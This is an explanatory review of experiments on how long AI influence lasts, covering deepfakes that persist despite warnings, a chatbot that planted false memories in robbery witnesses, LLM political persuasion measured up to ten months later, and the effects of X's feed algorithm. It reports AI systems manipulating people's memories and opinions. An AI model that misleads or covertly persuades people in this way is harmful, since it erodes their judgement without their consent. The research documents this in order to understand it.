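### Videos that people know are fake

A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered video in which someone appears to say or do something they never said or did. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, participants watched a fictional local official, John Carter, appear to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer appeared to confess to eating meat. Before watching, some participants saw a warning that the video was a deepfake, so these experiments test how well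 a warning prevents an effect and can't show how well a correction undoes one.

Participants rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". In the second experiment, people who saw the deepfake without any warning gave an average of 2.14. Those who had read the warning gave 0.62, and a comparison group, who couldn't hear the confession over the noise of a slot machine, gave −0.29. By the same calculation as before, 37% of the video's effect remained despite the warning. With a vaguer message, which said only that deepfakes exist, 42% remained. These groups had only 34 to 48 people each, too few to distinguish the two figures.

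Disbelief in the warning can explain only part of the result. In the first experiment, 52 people who had read the warning said they thought the video was a deepfake. Even so, 28 of them judged Carter guilty because of what he said in it, compared with 12 of the 100 people in the comparison group.

Carter doesn't exist, which makes the result harder to interpret. Participants might answer as they would about a film character, whose confession settles what happened in the story. Clark and Lewandowsky raise this problem and say they can't rule it out.

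Spearing, Norgard and colleagues followed this up in August 2026 with two much larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in the United Kingdom (*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*). Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake in which a witness accused a local politician of being the driver. A warning before the video reduced its effect on judgements of guilt, but people who got the warning still thought the politician guiltier than did people who had only read about the accident.

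In the second experiment, the researchers also had a voiceover introduce the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with old fraud convictions. The unflattering introduction lowered judgements of guilt, but the warning made less difference when the witness already looked unreliable. Together, the unflattering introduction and the warning removed only about half of the effect. A likely reason is that, as in the warehouse experiments, rejecting the claim leaves a gap in the story, which has no driver if the politician wasn't driving.

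*Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of fiction by using real politicians. The experiment tested more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands over a week in 2021. Some of the Americans saw a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the rioters who had broken into the Capitol, and some of the Dutch saw one of Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacking immigrants. According to *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026), viewers mostly found the videos hard to believe but still thought less of the politicians afterwards, especially if they had supported them before.

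Some participants read a point-by-point fact-check straight after the video. It made them believe the video even less, but it didn't repair the politicians' reputations. The damage had still largely faded by the end of the week. This change of attitude therefore resisted correction but didn't last, which measurements from the first day alone would not have shown.

Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, had more success with fact-checks. In an experiment with 2,085 people, fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal damaged an innocent politician's reputation. A journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage and sometimes eliminated it. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, got results in between. Information about deepfakes only sometimes weakened their effects, and then only somewhat.

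The fact-checks may have differed in how much false belief they had to correct. If people think less of a politician because they believe he took a bribe, showing that there was no bribe takes away their reason. But few of the people who watched the Pelosi video seem to have believed it, so a false belief probably wasn't what lowered their opinion of her, and a fact-check had little to correct. Perhaps the clip left an unpleasant association that wore off within days. This is a guess, since neither team designed its experiment to explain the other's result.

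### False memories

An AI can also alter what people think they remember. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), a chatbot interviewed witnesses to a robbery and made misleading suggestions, for example that one of the robbers had a tattoo. False memories made up 36.4% of responses immediately after the interview, compared with 26.8% for a chatbot that followed a script and 21.6% for a written survey with misleading questions. One likely reason is that the unscripted chatbot responded to people's answers and confirmed their mistakes.

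A week later, the rate for the unscripted chatbot was 36.8%, so the false memories hadn't faded. The survey group's rate had meanwhile risen to 29.2%, narrowing the gap from 14.8 points to 7.6. Part of the chatbot's effect may therefore have been to cause errors sooner than the cruder survey method would.

The best evidence on undoing false memories comes from an experiment in which human interviewers planted more personal ones. In *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed* (Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues, 2021), researchers worked with participants' parents to invent plausible childhood events, such as getting lost or having an accident. Over three interviews, the researchers asked participants about these events as if they had really happened. They put little pressure on some participants and used heavily suggestive techniques with others, such as asking them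 to picture the scene and urging them to try harder to remember.

At the end of the third interview, the researchers tried to correct the false memories without saying which events were false. They reminded people that a memory can come from a photograph or a family story, and explained that pressure to remember can produce memories of things that never happened. False memories fell from 56% to 23% among people who had been under heavy pressure, and from 27% to 15% among the rest, according to the summary in *Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024). Oeberst and colleagues found that the same techniques had much less effect on memories of real events.

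After a year, only 5% still had a false memory, but that figure reflects the combined effects of time, being told the truth in a full debrief, and having the chance to talk to their parents. About a quarter of participants still remembered the event or accepted that it had happened. Some of them may have been right, since many children get lost and a parent can forget it.

People can remember an event that they no longer believe happened, just as most people believe in their own birth without remembering it. Greene and colleagues retell the story of the psychologist Jean Piaget, who vividly remembered his nanny fighting off a kidnapper when he was small. He later learned that she had made the story up, but he could still picture the attack. Clark, Nash and colleagues (2012), in *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, produced the same state in the laboratory.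 They showed people doctored recordings of themselves performing actions they had never done, then told them which clips were fake. People largely stopped believing that they had performed the actions, but something like a memory of them remained.

Greene and colleagues cite strong evidence that people act more on what they believe happened than on what they can picture. If so, a debrief that removes the belief but leaves the picture mostly succeeds, at least for events in a person's own past. Deepfakes may be harder to correct, because many of Clark and Lewandowsky's participants knew the confession was fake and still used it.

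### Why some corrections work and others don't

Whether a correction is specific or general only partly explains whether it works. The corrective chat about conspiracy theories rebutted specific claims and succeeded, while the general debrief about biased autocomplete failed and ChatGPT's general disclaimer did almost nothing. But a point-by-point fact-check of the Pelosi video didn't restore her reputation, and Oeberst and colleagues removed many false memories with a general explanation of how such memories arise. Their explanation may have worked because people could apply it. Someone who learns that family stories can turn into memories can ask herself whether she remembers getting lost or only remembers hearing about it. It is much harder to tell which part of one's opinion on the death penalty came from a writing tool.

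Another possibility is that corrections undo beliefs but not attitudes. Someone's view of the death penalty depends partly on her values, and learning that a tool was biased gives her no reason to change them. However, opinions of the politician in Dan's study recovered, and readers' views on trickle-down economics partly did. Apparently, an attitude based on a false claim can change back when the claim is corrected. Attitudes based on something else may need a different remedy, or just a few days to change back.

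People may also hold on more tightly to what they have written themselves. Chan and colleagues found something similar with reasons that people had come up with on their own, and people using the autocomplete tool were building a case in their own essays. Williams-Ceci mentioned that people might adjust their opinion to match what they had written, infer their opinion from it, or find arguments for one side easier to think of. If they were inferring their opinion from the essay, learning that a biased tool had helped write it should have made it a less reliable guide to their opinion, so the debrief should have helped at least a little. If one side's arguments had become easier to think of, a debrief about bias would do nothing, and people would need to hear or write the case for the other side.

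The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Suggestions during writing shifted attitudes more than a list of arguments for the same side did, which shows that writing with the tool makes the change larger, but not that it makes the change harder to undo. Attitudes also shifted among people who rejected every suggestion, so adopting the AI's words can't fully explain the change.

The corrections also required very different amounts of effort from people. The conspiracy studies used a notice, a set of questions and a conversation of up to ten messages, while the autocomplete study used only a notice about bias. Any correction as long as the one in the conspiracy studies might have shifted attitudes to fracking, and the notice alone might have lowered belief in the conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues could have tested the effect of the notice by asking people to rate their belief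 between the notice and the second chat. The autocomplete research still lacks a test in which people who wrote with biased autocomplete have a conversation that argues the opposite case, to see whether their attitudes return to where they were weeks before.

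## How much AI persuasion remains after weeks and months

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure people's views within minutes of the conversation. A few research teams have asked the same people the same questions again weeks or months later, without trying to correct their views in the meantime. Their results range from no measurable fading after two months to the loss of about six-sevenths of the effect after ten months.

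### Two to three weeks

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. In one of them, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. After each rating, the participant talked for five minutes with a chatbot built on Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. In half of the conversations, the chatbot made small talk, for example about cats and dogs. In the other half, it argued for judging the act more leniently if the participant had rated it above 5, and more strictly if the rating was below 5.

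Forty-seven people rated the acts again 14 to 16 days later. When the chatbot had argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and was 6.81 two weeks later. Ratings of acts that people hadn't discussed also fell, from 5.58 to 5.55 and then to 5.38. Teng and colleagues conclude that the effect lasted and even grew, but subtracting this drift leaves a drop of 0.47 points both times, so 100% of the effect remained and it did not grow. Among the 26 people with whom the chatbot had also argued for strictness, the net rise was 1.25 points at first and 1.52 later, but that increase could easily be due to chance.

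The finding of "no fading" is weak because the study had so few people. On an index that combines both directions, the persuasive conversations scored 0.11 higher than the small talk on the day and 0.13 higher two weeks later. The published test result implies a 95% range of roughly 0.00 to 0.25 for the later figure, so the effect may have disappeared or more than doubled.

Another problem is that each person's first rating decided which side the chatbot took. Someone who rates an act an 8 will tend to rate it slightly lower the next time, even if nothing has happened in between, because an extreme score is partly due to chance. This effect, called regression to the mean, always moves ratings here in the direction the chatbot argued. The undiscussed acts don't correct for it, because their average mixes high first ratings with low ones. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled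 this explanation out. Choosing the chatbot's side at random would have avoided the problem.

The same conversations slightly changed how severely people wanted the wrongdoers punished, but that shift had disappeared on the overall index two weeks later. If both results are right, a five-minute chat can have a lasting effect on one judgement and only a temporary effect on a closely related one.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which an AI tried to either strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. It succeeded only in making people less confident in their views, and this effect lasted up to 21 days.

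### One month

In larger experiments, the persuasive effect clearly faded within a month. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for an assigned side of a British political issue in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Among people who had talked to GPT-4o, 36% of the effect remained a month later in one set of conversations covering ten issues, and 42% in another set covering many more. Both figures include only people who answered at both times. The researchers also debriefed everybody at the end of the first session, which may account for some of the loss.

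Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested AI persuasion on the US presidential election, about which most people had already made up their minds. In late summer 2024, more than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved almost 4 points out of 100 towards him, and Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved about 2.3 points towards her, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, reports that about a third of the effect remained a month later, which is little more than a point even for the Harris voters.

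### Two to four months

The best-known claim that AI persuasion lasts comes from an earlier paper, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in 2024. GPT-4 Turbo tried to talk 2,190 Americans out of a conspiracy theory that each of them believed. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and had not measurably recovered two months later. The more recent experiments in which GPT-4o talked people into conspiracy theories ended with a correction in the same sitting, so they can't show whether talking people into a belief has as lasting an effect as talking them out of one.

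*Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, measured attitudes four times after a conversation with GPT-3.5, an older and much weaker model. The model argued that people should be allowed to buy and sell kidneys, either by appealing to the overall benefit to society, moral duty or emotion, or by telling a story. Participants could reply three times. A comparison group wrote a paragraph about their own view instead. The experiment started with 632 Americans, of whom 499 answered again after one week, 449 after seven weeks and 350 after eighteen.

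In the thesis, attitudes after seven weeks differed significantly from their starting point only in the group that had heard a story. This does not show that only stories have lasting effects, because the story group only just passed the usual threshold for significance, the benefit-to-society group only just missed it, and the kinds of argument did not differ significantly from one another. After eighteen weeks, no single kind of argument had a significant effect, although all of them combined did.

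Even the combined result compares people with their own earlier answers. Over the eighteen weeks, support for kidney sales rose by 0.32 points on a 9-point scale among people who had talked to the AI and fell by 0.04 among those who had only written a paragraph. The 0.36-point difference was not statistically significant, and the test result implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.13 to 0.85. The AI had originally raised support by a little over half a point, so its effect may have faded completely or not at all.

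### Up to ten months

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest follow-up so far. The researchers compared recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders who ranged from ordinary volunteers to champion debaters and professional canvassers. People in Britain chatted by text about one of ten policies, typically for 14 minutes, while a comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political. In September 2026 the researchers invited everybody back, and 2,782 of the 4,055 people from the attitude experiments (69%) rated the policies again. Half of them did so ten months or more after their chat, and the shorter gaps were around five months.

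Among the conversations with a second rating, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, with a 95% range from 0.4 to 3.3. The researchers calculated that 14% of the effect remained. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers registered a plan in advance for the main experiments but not for the follow-up. People who had talked to an AI and people who had talked to a human were equally likely to return.

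The AI's persuasive effect may have started out larger than the humans' without lasting any longer. If the humans' effect had shrunk in the same proportion as the AI's, about 1 point of it would have been left, well within the range that the data allow (−1.1 to 1.9).

In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional canvassers each asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people another £1 and let them choose again. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this decision.

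The effect on donations may not have disappeared completely. The AI's lead over the canvassers fell from 14.7 pence to 1.4 pence (95% range −2.2 to 5.0) after four and a half months, so up to a third of it may have survived. Even if the effect faded completely, people would not get back the money they gave on the first day.

### Fast at first, then slow

If an effect loses the same fraction of its size every month, it has a fixed half-life, which is the time it takes to halve. For the AI's effect on attitudes, with ten months between the two ratings:

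half-life = 10 × ln 2 ÷ ln(12.9 ÷ 1.9) = 3.6 months

share left after one month = (1.9 ÷ 12.9)^(1/10) = 83%

At this rate, 10.7 of the original 12.9 points, or about 83%, would have been left after a month. But the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues found that only 36% to 42% of the effect was left by then, and Lin and colleagues found about a third.

The uncertainty in the ten-month figure isn't large enough to explain the difference. If the true remaining effect was 0.4 points, the bottom of the range, a constant rate of decay would still leave 71% of the effect after one month, or 50% if everyone had also answered after only five months. Conversely, an effect that shrank to 42% of its size every month would fall from 12.9 points to about 0.002 in ten months, which is too small for any survey to detect.

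The simplest explanation is that the effect fades quickly at first and slowly later. If 39% of the 12.9 points, or 5.0 points, is left after a month, the half-life during that month is about three weeks. The effect would then take another nine months to fall from 5.0 points to 1.9, a half-life of more than six months.

These figures come from different experiments, with different models and partly different issues. Nobody has yet measured the same large group after one month and again after ten. Sheen's thesis comes closest, and its results follow the same pattern. The gap between people who talked to the AI and people who only wrote a paragraph was 0.42 standard deviations at first, 0.26 after a week, 0.14 after seven weeks, and about the same after eighteen. The last two gaps are too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the thesis is only weak evidence for this pattern.

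The average effect can fade in this way even if no individual's effect does. If 60% of the initial effect had a half-life of one week and the other 40% had a half-life of seven months, 39% would remain after one month and 15% after ten, close to what the experiments found. The two parts could belong to different people, some of whom return to their old view within days while others keep the new one for most of a year. Both parts could also occur in the same person, who soon forgets the statistics that impressed her but keeps a vague sense that the policy is a good idea.

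Persuasion may fade less early on than the figures suggest, because the first measurement may be inflated. People who have just spent 15 minutes hearing the case for a policy may rate it more highly out of politeness, or because they can guess what the researchers hope to see. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such motives can hardly explain an effect that is still there months later.

None of this shows what happens after ten months. The remaining 1.9 points may keep halving about every six months, or they may be permanent. Surveying the same people again a year later would help distinguish these possibilities, though an effect that small is hard to measure even with thousands of participants.

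### What repeated conversations might do

All of these experiments followed up a single conversation, or a single conversation on each issue, but many people talk to a chatbot every day. Suppose that someone has one persuasive conversation a month, that each conversation adds d points, and that a share r of the total survives until the next one. The total T, measured straight after a conversation, stops growing when the new points exactly replace the faded ones:

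T = rT + d, so T = d ÷ (1 − r)

With d at 12.9 points and r at 39%, the total approaches 21 points. It would reach 12.9 points after the first conversation, 17.9 after the second and 19.9 after the third. Once near 21, it would fall to about 8 points before each new conversation. On these assumptions, monthly repetition makes the peak less than twice as high, but it maintains a change that would otherwise have mostly worn off, for as long as the conversations continue.

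The formula is very sensitive to r. A constant half-life of 3.6 months implies an r of 83%, and the total would then approach 74 points, which is impossible for anyone who starts in the middle of a 100-point scale.

A single value of r is also the wrong model if fading slows down, because what is left of an old conversation then fades more slowly than what a recent one has added. The more general formula adds up what is left of every earlier conversation:

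T = d × (1 + share left after one month + share left after two months + …)

With the invented 60/40 mixture, twelve monthly conversations would produce a total of 46 points, compared with 21 from the simple formula. The slow part accumulates, while the fast part hardly matters because it has almost gone by the next conversation. An effect that looks negligible ten months after one conversation could therefore matter a good deal for people who have many conversations.

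These totals all assume that the tenth conversation adds as much as the first, which nobody has tested. It would probably add less, because people who already agree have less room to move and the AI may have run out of new arguments by then. But repetition might also make each change last longer, as Sheen suggests based on older research on repeated messages. Hackenburg and colleagues call for future work to test whether repeated conversations "sustain or compound these effects".

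The closest evidence comes from *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026). In spring 2025, 770 Italians each had four weekly conversations with one of four AI models. Each person discussed climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics, and kept the same topic throughout. After each conversation, participants rated from 1 to 100 how convinced they still were of their original arguments. Ratings typically moved by only about 10 points from one week to the next, and people who began strongly convinced rarely became much less so. Participants, especially those who trusted AI, reported that the conversations had changed their opinions, but their ratings moved less than those reports suggest.

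This is evidence that four weekly chats aren't enough to wear down most people's convictions. The study doesn't test whether effects add up, because it had no group that never talked to an AI, and its website prompted participants to challenge what the AI told them. Only 814 of the 2,545 people invited completed all four conversations, so those who stayed may have been unusually patient or interested.

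Effects add up only if the AI also pushes in the same direction each time. A chatbot that criticises a policy in March and defends it in April may leave its user roughly where she started. Accumulation is a more realistic worry when a system has a constant slant, whether or not its developer intended it.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What the AI tried to change | Interval | Share of the effect left |
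|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgements | 2 weeks | About 100%, very uncertain |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Attitudes to British policies | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues | Support for Trump or Harris | 1 month | About a third |
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024 | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | About 100% |
| Sheen | Attitudes to kidney sales | 18 weeks | Anywhere from none to all |
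| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Attitudes to British policies | Mostly 10 months | 14% |

Sample size explains some of the disagreement. Teng and colleagues had 47 people at follow-up, too few to detect even severe fading, so their result hardly conflicts with the others. The conspiracy study is harder to explain, because it was large and found no fading after two months, while political attitudes had lost more than half of their shift after one month.

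How long AI persuasion lasts may depend on what people hear afterwards. Someone whom an AI has talked into supporting a tax rise will hear reasons to change back from opponents of the tax among her friends and in newspapers. Someone who has stopped believing that the moon landings were staged will mostly read things that agree with his new view. If this is right, AI persuasion lasts longest when it moves people towards what those around them already believe. A false belief would then fade faster in most people, but perhaps not in someone whose friends all share it.

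When researchers told people in writing that common myths were false, belief in the myths fell but rose again within three weeks. So a change in belief doesn't necessarily last longer than a change in attitude just because people can check beliefs against facts. The AI in the conspiracy study may have had a more durable effect because it answered each person's own reasons for believing the theory, which a standard text can't do. An experiment could test this by giving some people a conversation with the AI and others a written rebuttal of the same theory, then questioning both groups two months later.

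The strength of people's existing views seems to affect how far they move more than how quickly they move back. Voters in the American election study shifted by only 2 to 4 points, far less than people discussing British policies, but about the same share of the shift remained after a month. In a second experiment, Sheen expected people to be harder to persuade about free trade than about kidney sales because they would have firmer opinions on it. The AI, this time GPT-4o, shifted opinions on both topics by similar amounts.

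There is less evidence on types of argument. Psychologists have long held that attitudes last longer when people have thought carefully about the reasons for them. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore thought the AI's effects might fade faster than the humans', because its long, rapid messages gave people less chance to think of objections. They did not find that the AI's effects faded faster.

Sheen also asked people a week later what they remembered. Those with a more vivid memory of the conversation had changed their attitudes slightly more (a correlation of 0.12), but how accurately they remembered the arguments made no difference. Perhaps people keep the conclusion and forget the reasons, though a correlation this weak is only a hint of that. If they do, correcting them later would be harder, because rebutting a particular claim does little for someone who no longer remembers it.

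Effects on attitudes and actions may also fade at different rates. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation, and found that those that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. A donation may depend on how moved or obliged someone feels at the time, and such feelings could easily pass before the next request. But the follow-up on donations doesn't establish that the effects fade at different rates. The 60/40 mixture that fits the attitude results would leave about a quarter of the AI's lead over the canvassers after four and a half months. That is just under 4 pence, and the donation data are consistent with a lead of up to 5 pence.

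Finally, every share in the table covers only the people who came back. In Sheen's experiment, 45% had dropped out by the last survey, and in the ten-month follow-up, 31% had. Equal return rates after AI and human conversations make comparing the two fairer, but they don't show that the people who left would have answered like those who stayed. People who answer a survey ten months later may be more conscientious than average and may have thought harder about the original conversation. If so, the effect probably faded more among those who didn't return.

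## Experiments that take the system away

Unlike a persuasive conversation, which ends by itself, a feed algorithm keeps choosing posts for as long as someone uses the app. To find out whether its effects wear off, researchers have to turn the algorithm off and wait.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of the social network X (formerly Twitter) could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed only posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, which was the default, reordered those posts, hid some of them and added posts from other accounts. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid active users in the United States to spend about seven weeks on one of the two feeds, assigned at random. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 76% had previously used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological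 one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

Turning the algorithm on made people more conservative on an index of attitudes to policies and current events. They ended up 0.12 standard deviations to the right of people who had stayed on the chronological feed (95% range 0.04 to 0.21). Turning it off had no measurable effect. The estimate was 0.02 standard deviations to the right, and the published test result implies a 95% range of about −0.03 to 0.06, so the experiment would easily have detected a full return of 0.12. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other.

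The pattern is clearer in the raw answers, which cover the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, Ukraine's president Volodymyr Zelensky, and how many of people's top policy priorities were ones Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime.

| Feed before | Feed during the experiment | Trump investigations unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment | Republican share of priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
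| Chronological | Chronological | 19.6% | 33.4% | 37.8% |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 25.2% | 40.9% | 42.5% |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 23.4% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| Algorithmic | Chronological | 22.4% | 40.2% | 44.3% |

Only the people who used the chronological feed throughout gave distinctly different answers. Those who started using the algorithm during the experiment, those who had just stopped, and those who had used it all along gave similar answers. This pattern is consistent with hysteresis, a change that outlasts its cause.

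### Why the shift might outlast the algorithm

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect persists because of whom people follow. Political activists wrote 27.3% of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 21.5% of those in the chronological feed, while news organisations wrote 11.3% of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 26.7% of those in the chronological feed. People who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists. If they later turned the algorithm off, those activists' posts would still appear in their chronological feed.

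The researchers checked this with the minority of participants who had installed a browser extension that recorded both feeds. The share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed. People who turned the algorithm off didn't change the kinds of account they followed.

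If this explanation is right, turning off the algorithm doesn't fully remove its influence, because the user still follows the accounts it introduced. Part of the change would then be in her list of accounts rather than in her mind, and she could undo that part in a few minutes by unfollowing them.

New follows may not explain the whole shift. At the end of the experiment, 11.7% of the people who had switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who hadn't switched. That 3.7-point difference is smaller than the 5.5-point rise in disapproval of the Trump investigations, though both figures are uncertain and some people who already followed conservative accounts may have added more. The shift in views may also have caused some of the new follows, since people may start following accounts they now agree with. The experiment randomised feeds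 but not follows, so it can't show which caused the other. Researchers could test this by asking a random half of the people who leave the algorithm to unfollow every account they added while using it.

### Nobody went on and then off

In this experiment, one group's views shifted when the algorithm was turned on, and a different group's views stayed the same when it was turned off. To show directly that the effect outlasts the algorithm, researchers would have to follow the same people through both changes, and no participant went through both.

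People who had actively chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more often had a college education, and used X more for hard news than those who had stayed with the algorithmic default. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other on such characteristics, and the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off remained. They acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could still explain both which feed people had chosen and how they reacted to a new one. Perhaps turning the algorithm off changed little because it had never had much effect on the people who stayed with the default.

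Another difficulty is that many people in the chronological group had probably used Twitter's algorithm before they opted out, since Twitter introduced it in 2016 and made it the default. If exposure has a lasting effect, it should have already changed these people, and turning the algorithm back on should have had little further effect. It did have an effect, so the earlier change may have faded, which would be recovery and not hysteresis. Or the older algorithm may have promoted different posts, although earlier research that Gauthier and colleagues cite found that it already favoured right-wing content in 2016.

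The effect may also fade slowly. If the algorithm had originally moved its long-term users by the same 0.12 standard deviations, the range of −0.03 to 0.06 means that at least three-quarters of that shift was still present after seven weeks without the algorithm. The remaining shift might take a year to fade, or might never fade.

Researchers could distinguish most of these possibilities by moving users from a chronological feed to the algorithm for seven weeks, switching a random half of them back, and surveying everyone two months later. The X experiment is currently the best evidence that an algorithm's political effects can survive its removal, but that evidence is indirect.

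### What the Meta experiments tested

Before the X experiment, the best-known research on feed algorithms had found no political effects. During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to put consenting Facebook and Instagram users on chronological feeds for three months. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms, but that their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not significantly change. Yet according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), the share of their Facebook content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while their exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half.

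Other experiments from the same election reduced or removed other parts of the feed. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that cutting what 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes and beliefs. Another team removed reshared posts from the feeds of about 23,000 users for three months and found no change in political attitudes (Princeton SPIA, 2023). *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that removing political advertisements for six weeks had no detectable effect on polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates.

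All of these experiments took something away from people who already had it. They would show no effect whether the algorithm had never affected anyone's politics or had done so years earlier and the effect had stayed. They are therefore weak evidence that feed algorithms have no political influence, but better evidence that removing one for a few months doesn't reverse whatever influence it has had.

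The X experiment does not prove that Facebook's algorithm had a hidden effect. Many of the Meta results concern polarisation, and on X affective polarisation did not change even when the algorithm was turned on. The two sets of results agree on that measure, so there is no discrepancy for hysteresis to explain. Hysteresis could explain a discrepancy only in opinions about policies and events, which changed on X.

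Iyer lists two other explanations that the Meta researchers considered. Three months may be too short for polarisation to fall, and people on chronological feeds still saw posts that friends had found through the algorithm and shared. The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* concludes that the experiments were too small to test whether social media had contributed substantially to the nationwide growth in affective polarisation. It puts the effect of the changes to Facebook's feed at less than 0.03 standard deviations, compared with nationwide growth of 1.1.

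Changing the ranking of certain posts can still change how long-standing users feel. In the summer of 2024, researchers used a browser extension to re-rank posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democracy in the feeds of 1,256 American users of X, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. The algorithm stayed on, and only the position of these posts changed. Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation* reports that this changed how people felt about the opposing party within days. Such feelings may depend on what people have seen that week, and if so they should recover quickly once the hostile posts are gone.

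### Leaving the platform

Deactivating an account removes both the algorithm and the followed accounts. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is why deactivation experiments have found political effects while chronological-feed experiments have not. People who gave up Facebook for four weeks in 2018 became less politically polarised. In another experiment, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, researchers had some participants deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the 2020 election. Leaving Facebook seemed to lower support for Trump, but the effect did not reach the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

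People became less polarised after a month off Facebook in 2018. They may have returned to the views they held before they joined, or they may only have been hearing less about politics. Leaving Facebook also means missing news, friends' posts and advertisements, and gaining free time. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, which reports a deactivation experiment during the 2022 French presidential election, confirms earlier findings that people who leave know less about the news. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know what the same people thought before they ever used Facebook.

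Deactivating their accounts seems to make people slightly happier. The French study's pooled estimate across deactivation experiments is a 0.05 standard deviation rise in well-being, smaller than the 0.09 found in 2018.

### Habits after the payments stop

People who use an app every day may also come to want it more, and that change might survive a break. Economists describe such habits with a "habit stock", a running total of past use in which older use counts for less. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, write it like this:

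next period's stock = ρ × (this period's stock + this period's use)

The number ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the stock of past use carries over from one three-week period to the next. Each extra minute of stock adds λ minutes of present use. If someone cuts down for three weeks, her stock falls, so she should want the apps less for a while afterwards.

Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones in spring 2020. An app on each phone recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these. The researchers offered a random quarter of participants $50 for every hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150.

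| Period | Reduction compared with people who got no offer | Share of the initial reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks with payments | 56 minutes a day | 100% |
| Next three weeks | 19 minutes a day | 34% |
| Three weeks after that | 12 minutes a day | 21% |

Recovery here means that people went back to their phones. Three weeks of lighter use weakened the habit without breaking it. Allcott and colleagues could see the remaining effect shrink because they measured use twice after the payments stopped. The X experiment had only one survey after the switch, so its results can't show whether the effect was slowly fading or had stopped fading.

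The three reductions are enough to work out both numbers in the model:

ρ = 12/19 − 19/56 = 0.29

λ = (19/56) ÷ 0.29 = 1.2

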